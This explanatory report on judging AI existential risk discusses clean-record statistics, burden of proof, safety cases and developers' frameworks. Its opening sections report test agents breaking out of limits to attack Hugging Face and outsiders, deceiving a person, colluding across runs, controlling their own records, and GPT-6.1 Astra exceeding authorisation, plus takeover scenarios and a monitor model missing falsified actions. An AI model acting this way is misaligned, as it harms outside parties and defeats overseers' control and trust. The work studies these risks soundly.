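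Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35. The runs affected one another, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, so these figures shouldn't be treated as the models' natural rates of misbehaviour.

### Two readings of the incidents

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, thinks the attack is very bad news. Her personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), compares it with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. By that comparison, she writes, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." The agents in the attack cooperated on a large scale, pursued a project over many agents' lifetimes, and sometimes sacrificed their own scores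 to help the others. She expects that within six months frontier agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could then recruit later, more capable models until it controlled the company and eventually much more.

There is good evidence that the agents' attack on Hugging Face was more than an accident. Nobody told them to do it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that the training had rewarded probing of forbidden systems, which became more common as the run went on. A model that has learned such a habit will take it into other tasks. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 was the clearest example AISI had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person by an agent that nobody had specifically told to behave that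 way.

A less alarming explanation is that testers gave powerful hacking tools an impossible task and weak supervision. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets once they had internet access and no filters. AISI accepts part of this explanation. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But the error does not explain all of the behaviour, because AISI also found it in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

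A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, since a system trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to communicate or hide information. This is probably right about the motive, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because instrumental convergence doesn't require ill will. These agents sought access, allies and control over their own records for the sake of a test score.

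The two readings are compatible because they concern different conditions. The incidents are strong evidence about propensity, since they show that some models will break rules and deceive people to reach an ordinary goal. The evidence about defences is mixed. One human reviewer stopped the worst attempt in the British case, and AISI admits that the margin was sometimes narrow. At OpenAI the agents had days to work before anyone stopped them. But none of the agents sought to harm people physically or hold on to power, and everything they damaged can be repaired. Cotra's "50%" measures how far the agents' motives and cooperation have come, not the probability of takeover, and she concedes that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky.

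Her argument also depends on steps nobody has observed, above all that agents that cheat a scorer would go on to disempower people. METR's investigation could not settle this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The scope OpenAI agreed to did not cover that question or how the behaviour arose in training.

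The incidents are only indirect evidence about deployed models. The main model at OpenAI never reached the public, and AISI says the others were not commercially available in the configurations it tested. A hosted model with its filters on and few permissions may be much safer, but that protection would disappear if somebody stole or published the weights.

### What a clean record is worth

Defenders of a popular model can point to an enormous number of uses without a catastrophe. Statisticians can work out what such a record proves with the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n uses, one can say with 95 percent confidence that its probability per use, p, is at most 3/n. The rule assumes that p is small and the same for every use, and that no use affects any other. The chance of getting through n uses without the event is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to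 5 percent when np is about 3, so if p were larger than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

After a billion clean uses, then, the rate could still be as high as three in a billion, which would mean an expected 30 events in the next ten billion uses. The true rate may well be zero, since 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate, but the record alone cannot show that.

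The result looks worse in years. Two clean years leave an upper limit of 3/2, or 1.5 events a year, which would be one every eight months. A billion clean uses over those two years may seem to prove more, but they give the same limit. At 500 million uses a year, three events per billion uses is 1.5 events a year. Heavier use adds to a model's clean record and to its future opportunities for disaster in the same proportion.

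If even a single event would be unacceptable, a clean record has to be far longer than the future period it is used to judge. Showing that the chance of an event in that period is below 1 percent takes a clean record about 300 times as long. A billion uses without an event would therefore support that claim for only the next 3.3 million uses, which a service with hundreds of millions of users gets through in well under a day.

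Tong and colleagues tested for seven kinds of deceptive or manipulative behaviour, using 20 cases for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 never hid its ability in the 20 cases designed to tempt it to. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14 percent.

All these limits assume that uses are independent and alike, but uses of a language model are neither. A trigger that works on one copy may work on thousands at once. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were in effect one failure that spread. Conditions also change as developers add tools and permissions and attackers learn from one another, so last year's record may not apply to the current product.

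Most uses are also irrelevant because they give the model no opportunity to cause an existential catastrophe, as when it helps with a recipe or a school essay. If one use in a million puts the model in a position to do serious damage, a billion uses contain 1,000 relevant ones, and the upper limit for those is three in 1,000. The record would be even more misleading if a model or a user were waiting for a good opportunity, because the record would stay clean until that opportunity came.

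Somebody also has to notice the event. If monitors would miss half of all events, the upper limit doubles. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. By OpenAI's own timeline, an agent left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, nearly ten weeks before the alert that exposed the affair. One of its teams saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance. Anyone who asked in June whether OpenAI's agents stayed within their limits might well have been told that they had a clean record.

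A clean record is especially hard to interpret when the risk is extinction, because nobody would survive to record a failure. Imagine 1,000 planets on which AI is perfectly safe and another 1,000 on which it has a 50 percent chance each year of killing everyone. After two years, there are people on all the safe planets and on about 250 of the dangerous ones. All 1,250 populations have a clean record. The dangerous planets now make up a fifth of the inhabited ones, down from half, so survival is arguably still some evidence of safety. Some philosophers deny this, because no living observer could have seen anything else. Either way, survivors cannot treat their own survival as an ordinary run of successful trials.

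People can observe smaller events, such as break-ins, attempts at deception and disasters that kill some people but not everyone. A long and well-monitored record without any of these would be much better evidence of safety than the absence of extinction. After July 2026, nobody can claim such a record for the most capable models.

### A lesson from aircraft software

Engineers faced much the same problem with software that keeps aircraft in the air. A common target for such systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates this low in any practical amount of time. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would take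 more than 11 years to accumulate that much experience, and the rule of three requires three times as much. Any change to the software would also put the old results in doubt.

They also examined a way round the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions outvote one that fails. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two would hardly ever fail together. But different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the failures are independent enough to give such a low combined failure rate would take as much testing as showing that rate directly.

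Developers make a similar assumption when they use one AI model to watch another. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts for falsified actions, and it missed some that the investigators later found by other means. There is no sign that it covered anything up, but two models trained on similar data in similar ways may well share blind spots. If they do, multiplying their failure rates together gives a figure that is much too low.

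Language models accumulate operating experience faster than aircraft because millions of people use them at once, which makes frequent failures easier to rule out. But Butler and Finelli's result still holds for very rare failures, because the uses are neither independent nor alike and the product keeps changing. If the record were the only evidence, it would take three million clean years to support a claim that a model's yearly risk of causing extinction is below one in a million. Anyone defending such a figure has to argue from an understanding of how the model works and what contains it, which is the aim of a safety case.

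## Who has to prove what

Tests and clean records leave a lot of uncertainty about whether a model is an existential threat, so people often argue about which side has to prove its case. Sceptics say that anyone who predicts the end of humanity has to prove it, while people who fear a model say that its developer has to prove it is safe. Both demands sound reasonable, but they can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

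### Burden, standard and prior

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever has the burden loses if the evidence is not good enough. The standard of proof is how good the evidence must be. The prior probability, or prior, is how likely a claim seemed before anyone looked at the evidence in dispute.

Courts distinguish the burden of proof, the standard of proof and the prior probability that a claim is true. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case the claimant has the burden but usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Neither rule depends on the prior. Even if 95 percent of the people tried in some town are guilty, the prosecution still has to prove its case against each of them, because imprisoning an innocent person is such a serious mistake.

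Outside a courtroom, people often say "burden" when they mean the prior. If a neighbour says there is a fox in the garden, most people simply believe her. If she says there is a tiger, they ask for a photograph. She has made a claim both times, but the tiger seemed far less likely beforehand. (Most people would also keep their children indoors until the photograph arrived, which is a point in favour of precaution.)

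Similarly, people may disagree about who bears the burden of proof for a language model M because they compare it with different things and so start from different priors. Someone who puts the burden on those who claim M is a threat may be thinking of M as a software product, and no software product has ever caused human extinction, while someone who puts it on the developer may be thinking of M as the latest in a series of increasingly capable agents that nobody fully understands.

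A difference in priors can matter more than a test result. The imaginary test from earlier catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous after each test result, starting from four different priors.

| Prior | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 57 | 1 in 9,500 |
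| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 950,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 95 million |

Someone who first put the risk at 1 in 100 should be more worried about a model that passed the test than someone who first put it at 1 in 100,000 should be about a model that the test flagged. Both have reasoned correctly, so arguing about who has the burden of proof won't resolve their disagreement until they discuss why their starting estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

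But some disagreements really are about the burden of proof. Two people with the same prior may still disagree about whether M should stay in use until there is better evidence.

### The case for each rule

Under the critic's rule, whoever asserts an extraordinary danger must show that it exists. The best argument for this is that nobody can rule out every imaginable danger. A developer can answer the charge that M is able to break into a certain kind of industrial computer by having testers try it, but no developer can answer the charge that M might end humanity in a way nobody has thought of. If that charge were enough to stop a product, people could have stopped every important technology of the past. A restriction also takes something useful away from people who have done nothing wrong, and they are entitled to a reason.

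Under the precautionary rule, whoever creates a danger must show that it is acceptable. The rule is a strong form of the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. A milder form, in the 1992 United Nations Rio Declaration on the environment, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Unlike the strong form, it doesn't require anyone to prove that a product is safe.

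The best argument for the strong form is that the developer chose to build M, profits from it and knows the most about it. Outsiders usually can't examine the weights or training records, so they may be unable to run the experiment that would settle the matter. Everyone else shares the risk without having agreed to it. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio compares this with companies profiting from fossil fuels, and from drugs such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, while other people suffered the harm. He wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and complains that people who tell him not to worry cannot offer a reliable way to control even current systems.

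Bengio argues mainly about future systems that are smarter than humans. In the same 2024 essay, he says that systems at the time apparently weren't yet powerful enough to be catastrophically dangerous. His argument therefore puts a heavy burden of proof on the industry as a whole, but the burden on the developer of an existing model should depend on how capable that model is.

The two rules can be reconciled by dividing the burden. An accuser can reasonably have to go first, by describing a path to catastrophe and giving some evidence that M could follow it. The developer then has to answer. People still disagree about how much evidence the accuser needs at the start. The break-ins of July 2026, in which agents got out of a test and attacked outsiders, provide some, but an accuser still needs a reason to think that M could go from there to an existential catastrophe.

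### "Big bang, low bar"

In October 2023 the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that critics of AI warnings were ignoring a simple safety rule. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price proposed the slogan "Big bang, low bar" because he thought the rule needed one as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

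His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned about the seals six months earlier. The night before the launch was very cold, and they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay but gave way when NASA officials objected. In effect, NASA put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait, although a mistaken delay would have done far less harm than a mistaken launch. Its managers said they were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

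Price concludes that it should take much more to dismiss a warning of extinction than to take one seriously. He accepts that leading experts are on both sides of the AI dispute, but says anyone who finds this asymmetry unfair has not understood risk management. He therefore calls the dismissive editorial that *Nature* published in June 2023 "little short of reckless", because the journal could not have had the expertise to be so certain.

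Price is less convincing when he suggests a number. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A limit of one in 10 million per conversation would allow ten catastrophes a day for a model that has 100 million conversations daily. The same limit applied to a model's whole life would be extremely strict.

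Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner's classic 1953 argument is that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

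Heather Douglas has developed this argument, and Price quotes her comparison of hospitals with courts. Emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. Both are right, because the worse mistake is different in each place. People who disagree about M could usefully ask whether it is more like the patient or the defendant. It is more like the patient if it might end humanity, but the sceptic doubts that it might.

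Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, argued against Rudner that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is correct. Douglas concludes that scientists should have to think about the consequences of their mistakes because everyone else has to.

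People who test language models make such judgements whenever they decide how long to look for a dangerous ability, what score should count as a warning, and whether to report "no evidence of danger" or "evidence too weak to tell". They can't avoid all of these choices, but they can follow Jeffrey's advice as far as possible by publishing their estimated error rates, so that readers who are more worried about a different kind of mistake can apply their own standard.

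### When to restrict a model

Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, and a further argument is necessary to show that anyone should restrict a model. A simple decision rule supplies one. Restrict the model when

p × L > B

where p is the probability that the restriction averts the catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and B is the benefit that people give up because of the restriction.

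Suppose L is 8 billion lives, roughly everyone alive, and the benefits people would lose are worth as much as saving 80,000 lives. The restriction is then worthwhile if p is greater than 80,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 100,000.

A model with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that passes the imaginary test still has a 1 in 9,500 chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model is certain to cause the catastrophe unless somebody restricts it, and restriction is certain to work, p is also 1 in 9,500, more than ten times the threshold. Even if restriction averts the catastrophe in only one dangerous case in ten, p stays above the threshold. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would lower the chance of danger to about 1 in 90,000, which is still slightly above the threshold.

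At the same time, nobody has come close to showing that this model is dangerous, since only about 1 in 9,500 models like it is harmful. On this evidence, whoever assigns the burden of proof decides the outcome. The model stays in use if the accuser has to prove it dangerous by any ordinary standard, but it comes off the market if the developer has to show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

A sceptic can accept the rule and still reject the restriction by defending a lower prior. If the prior is 1 in 100,000, a pass lowers the risk to 1 in 950,000, well under the threshold. With these numbers, the test changes the decision only for people whose prior is between about 1 in 10,500 and 1 in 1.8 million. People with a higher prior would restrict the model even after a pass, and people with a lower one would allow it even after a flag.

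B depends on the restriction. An independent audit that delays a release by a week might do only as much harm as 80 deaths, so it would be worthwhile at any p above 1 in 100 million. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on would need a much better reason. Someone can therefore, without contradiction, take a threat very seriously, pay for more tests and leave the model on sale in the meantime.

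The probability that restricting M would avert a catastrophe, p, can be much lower than the probability that M causes one. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses M to cause a catastrophe, but in 95 percent of those cases the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model to do it. Restricting M alone then has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, which is below the threshold. Restricting both models, however, might be well worth it.

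### Objections to the rule

The larger L is, the smaller the probability that can justify a restriction. Many people think L should include future generations, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be at least 10 million billion future lives. With B still at 80,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 125 billion. Hardly anyone can say with confidence that a risk is below that, so almost any frightening scenario would be enough to justify a restriction.

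This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward or punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Bengio replies that the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that the losses need not be infinite, because many harms short of extinction would also be unacceptable.

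That is a good answer for AI policy in general, but it is much weaker for a particular model. The 5 percent is a forecast about AI as a whole, including systems nobody has built, and M's share of it might be very small. A better reply for M is to leave future people out of the calculation, as the figure of 8 billion does, and to count a probability only if somebody can describe how the catastrophe would happen and give evidence for the steps. When p is as small as 1 in 125 billion, nobody can tell whether a restriction would lower the risk or raise it.

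A restriction can raise the risk. Users may switch to an open-weight model with no filters, or a more careless developer may take the lead. Companies that were using M to find flaws in their own software may find them after attackers do. So p has to be the probability that the restriction averts a catastrophe minus the probability that it causes one, which can be negative.

B can also be much larger than 80,000 lives. If M speeds up medical research so much that withdrawing it would lead to 8 million deaths, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000, and the model with a 1 in 9,500 risk should stay deployed. Bengio argues that slowing down is still the better bet for more advanced AI, because it might mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later, while the alternative risks killing everyone. He also notes that many of the people who argue for speed stand to profit from it. They may still be right about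 the benefits, and people who needed the cure sooner would die because of a delay. But a developer can restore a hosted model within days if withdrawing it turns out to be a mistake, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a reason to prefer temporary restrictions while there is something to learn from waiting.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows p, the probability of an existential catastrophe. There is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and Bengio agrees that nobody can model future AI the way scientists model future climates. He thinks surveys of experts "send an important signal" but are not enough on their own to drive policy.

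One reply is that the rule doesn't require an exact value of p. Someone who knows the threshold only has to judge whether p is above or below it, which is sometimes easy. For a model that can't write a coherent paragraph, p is surely below 1 in 100,000. Price also usefully asks sceptics whether they have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken. Suppose a sceptic is 99 percent sure of an argument that M is harmless, and that p might be 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The 1 percent chance of error then makes p at least 1 in 100,000, which is the threshold.

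For the most capable models, reasonable estimates may range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. The rule then doesn't settle whether a model stays in use, but somebody still has to decide. A burden of proof is most useful here, because it determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, turns the precautionary rule into a proposal for regulating advanced AI. A regulator would list the main kinds of risk and set an acceptable limit for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, the developer would have to supply evidence that its risks were below the limits. Tests that merely failed to find a problem would not be enough.

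Wasil and colleagues illustrate this with limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and for AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a serious increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They stress that the numbers are only examples. They also don't make clear whether each limit applies to a single model or to the whole industry each year. If 1 in 100,000 applied to each model, a thousand models could together create a risk of about 1 in 100. The same limit on the whole industry each year would be far stricter.

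The proposal borrows from older industries, especially nuclear power. American regulators require reactor designers to show that damage to the reactor core is expected less than once in 10,000 years. In drug approval, another common comparison, a company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator does not have to prove that the medicine is harmful.

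AI regulators could fairly easily adopt these industries' burden of proof, but not their methods of meeting it. A drug company gives a fixed dose to thousands of patients and counts the side effects. No one can run such a trial for extinction, and M does not stay fixed, because people keep giving it new tools. Nuclear engineers can use the failure rates of pumps and valves to help estimate how often a reactor will fail. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

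Drug approval also shows how a heavy burden of proof can do harm. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and newspapers report on them, whereas people who die because it delayed a good drug rarely learn that the drug could have saved them. A regulator may therefore become too cautious, and an AI regulator would be under similar pressure. In aviation, excessive caution mostly costs money, so people object to it less.

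Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence a developer might offer. Behavioural evidence comes from what a model does in tests, cognitive evidence from examining its internal workings, and developmental evidence from how the developer trained it. They suggest testing the tools used to examine a model's internal workings. Testers would build some models that follow instructions honestly and others that do so only when they detect supervision, then use the tools to try to tell them apart in situations where they all behave identically. A developer who could pick out the deceptive models this way would have evidence that ordinary tests cannot provide. When they wrote, no one had results from such tools that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

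They also want regulators to examine the company itself. Good safety tests are of little use if thieves can steal the weights, if staff are afraid to report problems or if nobody has a plan for withdrawing a model in an emergency.

### A safety case, step by step

The usual way to present such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

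A safety case starts with a claim. M's developer might claim, for example, that M, as a hosted service with its current tools, cannot give untrained people the help they would need to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The argument for this claim might have four steps.

1. Untrained people cannot complete such a project without expert help.
2. The developer's tests cover the kinds of help they would need.
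3. M fails those tests.
4. If M cannot do something for the testers, it cannot do it for its users.

Each step needs its own evidence. For the first, the developer might ask specialists which stages beginners fail at. For the second, other specialists could check that the tests match those stages. For the third, the evidence is M's scores, which should include scores from a version retrained to stop refusing, because a model can refuse a task it is able to do. For the fourth, the developer could report how long the testers tried and whether an independent team also failed.

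A good safety case also includes the best rebuttals and the developer's answers to them. A critic might say that written questions don't test whether M can give the practical advice a beginner needs in a laboratory. The developer could answer with a trial that gives some beginners M and others only a search engine. A critic might also say that M was hiding its ability. The developer could then train M on a few correct answers, since a model that already has the skill should improve much faster than one that has to learn it.

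The argument is weakest at the fourth step, because users may find an ability that the testers missed. Nobody can rule out a better jailbreak next month. If M receives new tools, the developer has to make the case again.

Even a persuasive case can fall short of a strict standard. Suppose the developer is 95 percent sure of each of the four steps, and the steps are independent. The chance that at least one step is wrong is then about 19 percent. M may be harmless even if the argument fails, so suppose the chance of a catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 5,400. To get it below 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of every step.

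The argument fails at the third step for some of the most capable models, because several companies' tests in 2025 could not rule out such help. Their developers can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability, and have to argue instead that its filters keep the help from reaching dangerous people. That safety case needs different evidence and would no longer hold if somebody stole the weights.

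### Whether a demand for proof is a ban

Critics of the precautionary rule object that nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, or even what such a proof would look like, so a law that required one would in effect ban AI development. A weaker reading might be no better, because officials might ask for thousands of pages of documents that only the largest companies could afford to produce, or for proof of something easy to check that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that a model never uses a racial slur.

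Supporters reply that they are asking for evidence, not proof. No industry proves its products safe the way mathematicians prove theorems. A reactor designer has to show that core damage is unlikely enough, not impossible, and people still build reactors under that requirement.

The reply is correct, but it moves the disagreement to how strong the evidence must be. A developer can supply evidence such as "We spent six months trying to misuse the model and found nothing serious", but that falls far short of showing a risk below 1 in 100,000. If regulators insisted on that figure, the requirement might well amount to a ban on the most capable models, whatever they called it. It would barely affect weaker models, because it is easy to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill when it is nowhere near having it. Supporters of the precautionary rule should admit that it would have this effect,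 and some would say that is what they want.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI accepted part of this burden. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, called safety cases, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Before the attack on Hugging Face, reinforcement learning had also rewarded OpenAI's agents for probing forbidden systems, so a safety case produced only at release would have come too late.

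OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main technical measures. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, strengthen the barriers that keep models off outside networks, and watch for misbehaviour during training. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions, limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and block the run if it exceeds that limit.

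OpenAI's review process is more original. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team has to look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissenting report. The training team then has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

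These measures follow the precautionary rule closely. The dissenting report ensures a serious rebuttal to the safety case, and the vetoes let a single unconvinced reviewer stop a run. But all the reviewers Bu names work for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could have a sound safety case for its training but none for its release.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full list a good one to aim for and thinks it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried it out. He does not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a list of known dangers can leave out one nobody thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

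OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models because one of them had got round its internet restrictions. It resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, and said it had added safeguards. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks later METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. These outside testers found the weaknesses while training was under way, and the weaknesses were in containment, one of the main things any such safety case relies on.

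The dissenting reports will be useful only if staff feel free to write them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. Accounts of the reason differ. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before it reaches the public. Two weeks later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την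 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they did not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments might play.

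## Developers as judges of their own models

In practice, the company that built a model is the first, and often the only, party to decide whether it is safe enough to release. The leading developers follow similar written frameworks. The company sets capability thresholds in advance, tests the model against them and judges whether the model has reached any. If it has, the company adds the safeguards it promised for that level. The company then releases the model, restricts it or withholds it.

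Test scores are rarely conclusive, so a few people have to make a judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts write a risk report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards. Its approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

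### How much harm the frameworks have in mind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A 2023 beta version covered harm on a similar scale but added that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". The 2025 definition has no such clause. It still covers extinction, but a model could also meet it with harm far short of an existential catastrophe, such as the deaths of 8,000 people, about one millionth of the world's population.

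Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses "existential threats" in the ordinary sense and gives no probability, no path to such an outcome, and no test for whether a model has become such a threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on particular abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and not on a model's chance of ending humanity.

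Anthropic comes closest to such a criterion in its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model reaches it if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems, and if it could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic mainly worries that a model used inside an AI company might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Such a model would be a precursor to the catastrophe or a risk factor for it, but not necessarily a direct threat.

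Because companies set the thresholds so far below extinction, the results are better evidence that a model isn't an existential threat than that it is one. If a model can't help anyone kill thousands of people with a pathogen, it can't help them kill billions that way either, but a model that can help kill thousands may still be far from being able to help kill billions. A good result also rules out only the dangers that the company thought to list.

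### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after tests over the previous few days showed large advances in the model's programming and hacking. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

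A model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many important, well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it had a final result. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the model's test environments, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning during training and testing so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

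On 1 September OpenAI confirmed its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. It planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days to a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

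OpenAI released Astra even though it had rated the model Critical, the highest danger level in its framework. The rating determined which safeguards OpenAI added and who could use the most dangerous abilities. Releasing it this way may have been sensible, since defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. But the product's safety depends on how well the filters restrict access to the abilities of the underlying model.

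In late September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This judgement was about propensity, whereas the Critical rating had been about capability, and the two had opposite results. A company can filter users' access to a dangerous skill, but it is much harder to filter a model that oversteps its instructions, because the model may do so while working for an honest user.

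### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

When a developer treats "cannot rule out" as a reason to act, it accepts part of the burden of proof. The developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and if the tests are inconclusive, the stricter safeguards apply. This is the precautionary rule applied to one ability at a time.

A developer that follows this rule will often take precautions it did not need. Suppose it acts whenever there is at least a 10 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. When the chance is only 10 percent, nine out of ten precautions will be unnecessary. The policy is still good if missing a real danger is more than nine times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard. That is surely true when the danger is thousands of deaths and the safeguard is a filter.

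An outsider can learn very little about existential threat from the same phrase, "cannot rule out." On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could break into well-defended computers, but it had not found that Astra could do so. Even the later finding concerned only one part of what a takeover would require. People who quote the phrase as an admission that Astra might end humanity are confusing the ability OpenAI was testing for with a much larger one.

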